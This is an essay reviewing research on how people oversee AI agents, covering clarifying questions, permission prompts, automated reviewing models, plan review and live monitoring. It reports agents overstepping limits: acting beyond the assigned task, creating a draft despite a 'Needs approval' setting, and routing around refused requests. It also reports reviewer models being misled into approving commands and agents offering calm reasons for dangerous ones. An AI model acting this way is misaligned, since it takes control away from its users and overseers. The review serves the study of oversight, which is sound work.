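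The calculation also leaves out the option of doing something milder, such as archiving the receipts. Horvitz addressed this separately by recommending that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week in the calendar. He also recognised that an interruption is more disruptive at some moments than at others. People wanted more time with a long message before LookOut offered help, so he added a model of when to step in. Users could also change the values or the thresholds. But the example still assumes that the user knows the answer, and that being asked doesn't affect how carefully she checks the result.

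### Whether agents ask when they should

Pu and colleagues tested how agents behave when their instructions suggest that questions burden the user. They removed details from tasks and let the agents question a simulated user, an AI model with access to the missing details. When the instructions described this user as waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described a very busy executive, it asked 124. Horvitz's rule recommends a change in this direction, but the change reduced the benefit of asking. Questions raised the share of subgoals completed by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the busy one.

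Some models asked questions much more often than others. On 100 tasks that used several connected tools, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task in its original form at least once in three attempts. With details removed, it solved 47% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could, so asking made up for much of the missing detail but not all of it.

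A model may also be able to tell that a request is unclear and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, now well out of date, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked the questions, the models typically answered directly more than 95% of the time. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that people find helpful and gives models little incentive to show uncertainty.

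Newer models still rarely ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as computer-use agents. An AI model played 44 invented people and reworded 74 tasks in their voices. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions, but 44% with the reworded ones. Agents could ask up to five questions in each run, but they asked only 609 across the study's 3,330 runs, and just 24% of those were about a requirement the user had left out.

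Unasked questions don't explain the whole drop. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned and got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user wanted it to, and the automatic checker counted that as a failure. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question didn't make up the loss, and neither did giving it the user's profile. The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones because they could look up the original instruction whenever the agent asked about it.

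An agent sometimes needs details that only the user knows. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave seven phone agents 130 incomplete tasks in which each missing detail was either in a record of the user's past activity or known only to a simulated user. The agents had particular trouble with details they could get only by asking. An agent with access to years of a user's mail may ask less and may often be right, but it can't learn from old messages that she wants something different this time.

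### Examples, explanations and questions

Many products open with example tasks. Operator's first screen showed a grid of them, and participants in Shome and colleagues' study still didn't know how much detail to give. The study didn't compare screens with and without examples, so this is weak evidence against using examples. They probably help people see what they can ask for, but an example such as "Plan a weekend in Lisbon" doesn't show which details the user should add. Templates with blanks for the budget, dates and number of beds would show that better, at least for common tasks, and Shome and colleagues recommend templates.

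A plain statement of what an agent can and can't do would address a different confusion. If Operator had explained at the start that it made slides in Google Slides and would need the user to sign in, its request for the user to take over might have made sense. In support of this idea, Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that people became better at spotting faulty home automation rules after reading an explicit description of how rules start. Changing only the wording of rules is less dependable. In a second, observational study, the same researchers found that using "when" for events and "while" for states seemed to help people tell the two apart. However, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, suggests that "when" may work no better than "if". An agent is also harder to describe than a rule, because what it can do varies with the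 task and the website.

Clarifying questions can bring out details that no opening screen could anticipate. Morae, an agent for blind and low-vision users, pauses when it reaches a choice that belongs to the user. Letting users edit the agent's plan before it starts can also bring out missing details. But *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that telling a model to ask when unsure isn't enough. In its experiments, models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail, so the researchers trained a model on when and what to ask.

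Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve results, either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. A model trained to prefer relevant questions that the user could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Whether the user can answer matters even more when the user isn't a programmer. The secretary can say whether she needs old receipts, but she may not know whether the agent should apply a filter on the server or on her own computer.

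Even good questions can have a side effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues measured it in *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 people. Participants read an AI assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's reply followed their answers. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one version, the assistant respected a person's wish to install the lock himself but recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

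People who had answered questions were more satisfied than the other group. They spent less time reviewing the replies (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They also accepted more of the correct replies, so the questions seem to have made them less critical in general. They accepted 60% of the faulty replies when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. An agent that asks the secretary which senders matter may therefore sort her mail better but make her less inclined to check it.

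The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply, though in real products the two usually occur together. Participants also judged a recommendation they could still change, whereas an agent may already have acted by the time its user reads the result.

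## Setting and approving permissions

A clarifying question helps an agent work out what the secretary wants, while an approval prompt comes after the agent has chosen an action. The secretary can answer every prompt herself, let a second AI model decide, or write rules in advance.

### From tool call to action

The model inside an agent can act only by writing a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its settings, for another program to carry out. To clear old receipts, the secretary's agent might call a mail tool named "batch_modify" with a list of 412 messages and the label "trash". The program that runs the agent checks the call against the permissions, then sends it to the mail service, refuses it or shows the secretary an approval prompt. The agent reads the result and chooses its next step. Because the check happens outside the model, it still applies when the agent fails to follow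 an instruction such as "ask me before deleting".

The check can have several stages. In the version of Claude Code that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes, calls that only read or search run without review, as do most calls that match the user's "always allow" rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, since the user can inspect them later. Everything else goes to a second model, which sees what the user wrote and which calls the agent has made. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence it to approve a call. The second model first makes a quick yes-or-no check, tuned to err towards blocking, which clears most calls. It then reasons about the rest in a slower check. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the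 program stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to make automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required new approval for every action that involved a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. They found no permission settings in its agent mode, which worked through a remote browser.

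### Names that hide consequences

The person approving a tool call needs to know what it will do, and the tool's name doesn't help much. Depending on its settings, "batch_modify" might mark messages as read, archive them or put them in the trash. Developers name tools for other developers, and many prompts show users the technical details unchanged. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Others ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

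*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which even a programmer would have to open the script to see.

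Users can't safely rely on an agent's own explanation of a command, because the agent can give a calm reason for a dangerous one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that a prompt show the program's own warning before the agent's description. It also suggests that a notification on a locked phone should let the user deny a flagged action but not approve it.

A more ambitious remedy is to let users write rules about consequences instead of tool names. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools. An AI model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels what the tool can do, such as spending, sending, deleting or reading sensitive data. When the agent calls the tool, the software looks up the labels and applies the strictest of the user's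 rules that match. The secretary could then write "never delete" once, without knowing which of her mail service's tools delete things.

To test the model's labels, Yan chose 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and three people labelled them independently. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model matched the human labels on the main action for 90% of those 100, and on the complete set of actions for 69%. Across all 120 tools, the model got the complete set right for 72.5% by reading the descriptions, while searching for words like "delete" got it right for 43.3%.

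These errors matter more once a rule depends on the model's labels. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools it should have left alone. When Yan sent the cases where the model was unsure to the user, misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Most of the remaining misses were mistakes the model made confidently, which no such fallback can catch. The labels also changed between runs for five of the ten difficult tools that the model classified ten times each.

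A deeper problem with labelling tools is that a label describes everything a tool can do rather than what a particular call does. If "batch_modify" is labelled "delete", the secretary's rule also stops the agent from archiving with it. The tools' makers also supply the descriptions, and Yan didn't test what happens when a maker lies. Yan concludes that the mapper isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

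### Three designs, one simulated day

Even with better labels, people might not be able to use rules like these to protect themselves. Yan's main experiment tested whether they could, using labels checked by hand in advance so that the mapper's mistakes could not affect the results. It compared the three designs in a sample of 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised an agent through the same scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, and the screen showed a plain-language description of each, with any amount or recipient. Eleven were part of the assigned job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

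Thirty-four people approved or denied every action. For another 44, a model had reviewed each action beforehand, allowing eight and passing ten to the user. Those ten included all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people set their own rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically for this group.

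| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action, which let through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the actions that the job required went ahead in all three groups. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from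 chance.

### Why the rules protected so little

Participants left most permission decisions for later. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The agent attempted seven overreach actions for each of the 35 people in this group, or 245 in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the remaining 199 and approved 133.

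That explains how the overreach got through, but people in the other two groups also faced prompts and refused more of them. Selection may explain part of the difference. Someone who strongly objects to an agent reading private messages may have written a "never" rule and so never seen that prompt, which leaves more permissive people to answer it. But selection can't explain all of it. Even if the rule writers had been asked about the 46 actions that their rules settled and had refused them all, they would still have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Fatigue doesn't explain it well either, since the rule writers saw about 11 prompts and the other group saw 18. Perhaps the rule writers assumed that anything still reaching them had passed some kind of check, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

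The pattern held for every overreach action. The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
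| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Not every approval was a mistake, because Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant welcomed it. Many people would be glad of the call to the airport, and excluding it lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. Participants' answers to questions before the day began provide stronger evidence of a problem. In 56 cases, the agent asked someone in the rules group to approve something they had said it should never do, and they approved it in 24. Some may have changed their minds sensibly when they saw the details, but 17 of the 35 people approved such an action at least once.

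In the model-review group, the reviewing model flagged every overreach action, but users approved 46% of them. Seven of the ten prompts this group saw were for overreach actions. Participants had no way of knowing that a prompt usually meant something was wrong, because the instructions said only that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but it would also have stopped the agent from booking the ride to the airport.

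People can have good reason to hesitate over a "never" rule, because three of the four categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A "never spend" rule, for example, would also have blocked the ride the user wanted. The exception was private information. The job didn't require any, so a "never" rule wouldn't have blocked anything the user wanted. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", but they had to write the rule before seeing what the day involved and couldn't have known that "never" would have no downside.

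Participants in all three groups reported high control, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rule writers and the others. A company that tested these designs by asking users how in control they felt would have missed the difference in protection.

The experiment was a short simulation. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, the money and messages weren't real, and the rules came in four coarse categories. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules. Recruitment is another weakness, because Yan, the only author, first assigned people to groups at random and later added participants to the rules group alone. The result doesn't seem to depend on those additions. Among the 94 people from the randomised stage, those who wrote rules blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved every action, though only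 16 of the 94 wrote rules. The direction of the finding looks fairly solid for this task, but it is much less certain how large the gap would be with somebody's own bank account.

### What phones had already shown

Ordinary smartphone users faced permission decisions more than a decade earlier. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list when installing an app. Among the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Among the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

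The warnings were useful to some people, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority might protect the rest by writing reviews. This works for an app that millions of people install, but much less well for an agent, because its next action depends on what is in one person's inbox.

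In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied what access people would have refused apps if their phones had given them the choice. They lent 36 people phones modified to record each time an app used a protected resource over the course of a week. In one case, a music app scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while a participant was playing Solitaire. When participants were later shown such moments, they wanted to block more than a third of them. Their answers depended on how private the data felt and whether they could see why the app needed it.

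Wijesekera and colleagues thought that frequent prompts about harmless requests would teach people to approve everything. They proposed software that would predict which requests a user would find surprising and ask only about those. Automatic review in today's agents uses much the same idea, but the task is harder because an agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed beforehand, whereas Android 2.2 had 134 defined permissions.

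### How people answer prompts at work

Software practitioners now answer more of these prompts than anyone else. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

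The practitioners did pay more attention to riskier requests. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider system privileges, and nearly two thirds looked more closely at anything unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. But 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and the secretary's agent needs that access from the start to do any of its job.

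Interviewees gave practical reasons for reviewing less carefully. One complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others had deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, since the user may just be tired or in a hurry.

Users also can't always tell what a refusal covers. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected what he had refused. If the secretary denies a request to delete the district's messages, the agent might archive them instead, which may be fine, or create a filter that hides them, which isn't. A "deny" button rejects only one call, and most prompts give her no way to reject the whole idea if that is what she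 meant.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and 97% might be close to the right approval rate. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when they can form an opinion about what they are shown. Most of Anthropic's paid testers also approved a clearly dangerous command, so the 97% approval rate seems to reflect habit more than judgement.

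Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by agents. Among the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% approved more over time, and they also examined the code less. In a 16-person study of a permission tool called Conleash, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three participants normally read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Using "Always Allow" this way is more worrying than approving a single action unread, because it creates a standing rule that nobody has thought about.

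### Letting a model decide

Vendors have responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and asks the user before going outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced those prompts with a separate reviewing agent. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so it interrupted users three times instead of 720.

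Claude Code's August switch to automatic review now covers every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that the same switch would soon apply to new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. This second step matters more for people like the secretary because it extends automatic review beyond programmers.

The best evidence for automatic review is Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the company's reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The model blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the model had allowed. The model also didn't get worse as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review contained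 a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

The day after Anthropic published these results, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that automatic review is better than constant approval. He pointed out that 11% of the harmful commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety results.

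Automated reviewers still miss some overreach. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. "Clear out my inbox" could be misread in the same way. Anthropic described its product as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overreach cases, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled it into approving commands, so it offers no guarantee. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that Anthropic's early version missed 81% of unsafe actions on deliberately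 ambiguous tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where an agent can do a lot of work on copies inside a sandbox and a bad edit is usually easy to reverse. The secretary's agent works on her real mail, so almost everything it does there would count as stepping outside the sandbox. It can't try out a reply to a parent on a copy first.

Users may also not know that a model is deciding for them. The Claude chatbot let users mark a tool as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but the chatbot created one without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unapproved draft does little harm, but users who select "Needs approval" expect a prompt, and they could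 be sure of preventing automatic approvals only by disabling the tool entirely. Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default.

### Which decisions to leave with the user

The case for fewer prompts is strong for actions that practically nobody would want, such as sending a password file to a stranger. People are poor at spotting such an action in a long series of routine ones, and a model is much better at it. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent prompts also drive people to switch off the restrictions entirely or to write rules so broad that they permit almost any command.

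A lounge pass, by contrast, isn't dangerous, and skill at spotting danger won't help a model determine whether this traveller wants to spend $25 on one. Only the user knows, so the decision should be hers, even if she makes it quickly and sometimes regrets it. The same goes for whether an agent may read her private messages. Vendors have a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, which is another reason to let users see and change what the reviewing model approves.

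Reducing prompts therefore helps only if the right ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. One policy prompted users only about payment amounts and new payees. Attacks still succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session, and 0.25 of that came from actions the policy had allowed without a prompt. The figures depend on assumptions about how fast people tire, but one of the loopholes exists regardless, because a rule that requires approval for large payments will allow any number of small ones unless it also limits the total.

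People might find it easier to commit to narrower rules. The secretary could let the agent write to addresses at her own school and have it ask about all others, instead of choosing between "never send" and "ask before sending". Participants in the Conleash study granted limited permissions of this kind 3.5 times as often when the tool offered them. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals, such as for messages to the same colleague, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues' warning applies here, because she may have approved the messages only because she was busy. Asking her to confirm the rule offers some protection, though not much for people who click "Always Allow" to dismiss a prompt. It would probably help to show her which of last week's actions the rule would have covered, and Yan recommends a similar preview for "ask" rules.

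Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also say whether the user can reverse the action. For reversible actions, Yan proposes replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The secretary might then allow all archiving, limit sending to her colleagues, and see a prompt only for permanent deletion and for mail to parents. She would have far fewer prompts to read, but Yan's evidence makes it doubtful that she would read them any better. The people who wrote rules saw 11 prompts instead of 18 and still approved more of the overreach.

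## Reviewing plans and following work in progress

An approval prompt covers one action and appears only when the agent is about to take it. Some agents also let the secretary read the plan before work starts and watch the steps as the agent takes them, which gives her two more chances to catch a problem before it does harm. A plan also lets her reject a whole idea, such as creating filters, instead of refusing one call at a time.

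### What each view has to show

Suppose the agent proposes to archive newsletters and shop mail, unsubscribe from senders whose messages she hasn't opened in six months, and create filters for future mail. The word "unsubscribe" may well remind her of the safety bulletins. But she can't tell that the agent will treat payroll notices as newsletters, because the plan doesn't mention them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of an action.

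A useful plan has to show what it will affect ("archive 412 messages from these 38 senders"), list the agent's assumptions and mark the steps that the user can't reverse. It also has to stay current. An agent may change course when a search finds nothing, and the user's approval of the old plan doesn't cover the new one.

A live view has to show what the agent is doing, what it is acting on, and whether the last step worked. It must also leave the user enough time to react. According to the review, if an agent asks about an irreversible action after taking it, the user has only been notified and has no control.

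Many computer-use agents show a text description of their plan beside a live picture of the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages that used manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Eight participants described switching between the two panels, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Even so, in 14 of 16 tasks participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. Much of the benefit came from caution. Participants often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them but left the task unfinished. Live views also depend on the user being able to see the screen.

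### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that lets users both review an agent's plan and intervene while it works. The user and the agent first agree on a list of steps, which the user can edit before and during the work. While the agent is running, the user can take over its browser, for example to sign in to an account, and then hand it back. *Action guards* make the agent ask for approval before steps that are hard to reverse. The user can also run several tasks at once and return to whichever one needs attention.

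The last feature conflicts with live watching. If the secretary has one agent sorting mail, another booking a bus and a third filling in a form, she can't follow any of them closely. She then depends on the plans she read earlier and on the action guards, which are approval prompts and can fail as other prompts do. Having these controls on the screen doesn't show that people use them well, and Microsoft released Magentic-UI partly so that researchers could study such questions.

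### Preventing problems and correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent, which differed in what the person delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Forty-eight people used these strategies on live websites. The researchers separately measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often the user successfully intervened once the action was visible.

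Agents took problematic actions less often under strategies built around a plan, but users did not become correspondingly better at correcting the ones that remained.

Showing users a plan can reduce harm without making them better at catching problems. Suppose, hypothetically, that without a plan an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 jobs and the user corrects 10, leaving 30 uncorrected. With a plan, the agent does so in 20 of 100 jobs and the user corrects 5, leaving 15. The number of uncorrected problems halves, but users still correct only a quarter of the problems. A company that counted only uncorrected problems might conclude that plans had made users more vigilant, and then rely on that vigilance where plans don't help.

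Agents may stray from the task less when they have a settled plan to follow, so the lower rate of problematic actions doesn't by itself show that users found errors in the plans. In interviews, whether people intervened also seemed to depend on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A stop button doesn't help someone who sees only an ordinary page loading when the agent is about to accept a subscription.

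### Whether people can judge a plan

An earlier experiment suggests that people may miss bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest left everything to the agent.

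Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. They also rated the plans from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover the groups' averages.

| Task | Agent's original plan | Plan after users could edit it | Well-placed trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
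| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

Trust was well placed about 50% of the time in every group, whether or not people could edit the plans. Since three of the six original plans were correct, someone who trusted all of them without reading them would also have been right 50% of the time. Editing improved the worst plan slightly but made all three correct ones worse. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

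The measure is harsh on people who trusted the plan for the credit card bill. Their trust was fairly reasonable, because the agent produced the right result 78% of the time when it worked alone, despite a flaw in the plan. Trust was more troubling in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions unless someone split the step. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, and none got the correct result.

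An ordinary reader would probably find nothing wrong with that plan, since it included both transactions. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but participants had to remember it and apply it to text that otherwise made sense. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, which would have made the missing transaction much easier to notice.

Even with a top-rated plan, the agent still produced the wrong outcome in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. For the trip to Japan, it often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. Only 3% to 6% of the results for that trip were correct when the agent carried out the steps alone. When users reviewed each action, the share rose, but only to 22% or 23%.

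The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, and newer agents should make far fewer of these mistakes. It is less clear whether people have become better at finding those that remain. Participants also couldn't return to the plan after execution began, even if they learned from a failed step what was missing.

### A spreadsheet agent that pauses at decisions

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, because reviewing the finished work comes too late. Their agent, PISTA, works inside Microsoft Excel, where a grid of numbers can hide a wrong formula.

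Eight people first tried a simpler version that paused after each step to explain it and highlight the changed cells. Participants liked the pauses, but the highlighting didn't show how the agent had calculated the new values, and opening hundreds of cells to find out was impractical. Five people hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps. All eight wanted help working out what to question.

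PISTA therefore pauses only when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the change and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, so the user checks one formula even if it fills 500 cells. The user can correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA reruns them as a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison. Before starting, PISTA lists choices the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

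Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one financial task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and summarised them.

| Average per session | PISTA | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in users' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per instruction | 13 | 28 |

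The researchers report statistical significance only for the last two differences. PISTA helped people understand what the agent had done and let them make short corrections instead of describing the whole job again.

Sabouri and colleagues also conclude that users caught errors they would have missed in a later review, and the examples are plausible. One participant said the steps had drawn their attention to a formatting rule they wouldn't have thought to check. Five said the list of choices at the start had flagged discrepancies they would have overlooked, and one of them said that the correct output would have been zero without going back.

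But this conclusion rests on what people said in interviews, and nobody can be sure what they would have missed. The study had no second group that carefully reviewed the same finished spreadsheets. The count of problems also includes some that the software detected, and finding a few more problems didn't make the spreadsheets noticeably better.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers checking an agent's work, distinguishes *perceived* oversight (how careful and successful people think they were), *behavioural* oversight (what they did to check) and *effective* oversight (whether they found and dealt with a defect). PISTA's users felt more in control and understood more, but the evidence that they oversaw the agent more effectively is much weaker.

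Greater trust could undo some of the benefit. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking, although sessions with PISTA met only about half of the requirements on average. Sabouri and colleagues consider trust built through participation better founded than trust in a finished result. That may be true for people who examine each step, but someone who clicks through without examining anything can become just as confident.

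### What people say they want to see

Apple researchers asked more broadly what information and controls users want. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine agents and revised their list of design issues after interviewing eight practitioners. The final list has 21 issues in four groups: the user's request, explanations of the agent's activity, user control, and the user's mental model.

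They then ran a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. Twenty participants typed requests to an "agent" and watched it book holiday homes or shop online, while a researcher in another room moved the mouse. The researcher made deliberate mistakes, such as choosing the wrong dates or repeating the same steps while looking for a yellow iPad mini.

Participants' wishes depended on the situation.

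| Situation | What participants tended to want |
|---|---|
| A low-risk job with a clear goal | Signs of progress and a short summary at the end |
| A choice that the request didn't settle | The agent's reasoning or, for some people, a question |
| An unfamiliar website or procedure | Explanations and pauses along the way |
| A departure from the agreed plan | A notice of what changed and why |
| A payment, message or irreversible step | A request for approval just before it |
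| A mistake | A way back to an earlier step without starting over |

Some participants always wanted a plan, to check that the agent had understood them, while others saw a use for plans only when a job was long, risky or new to the agent. Participants agreed more about watching the agent work. They wanted its actions to be visible but said they were unlikely to follow them in detail, because using the agent would then save little time. One participant complained about explanations that merely announce a click on the only available button, and wanted to hear about decisions instead.

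Many participants used the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck. One pointed out that the button isn't enough if nobody is watching. Some imagined an agent that could tell whether its user was paying attention. If the user was away, it would make low-risk choices itself and report them later, but wait for the user before doing anything risky. This would spare people many interruptions, though it relies on the agent to judge which choices are low-risk.

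The participants were 20 employees of one large technology company, all of whom already knew something about computer-use agents. They described what they would want, which can differ from what they would use when busy. Cheng and colleagues present their list as a set of design choices and don't say which are best. They also left accessibility out of the study.

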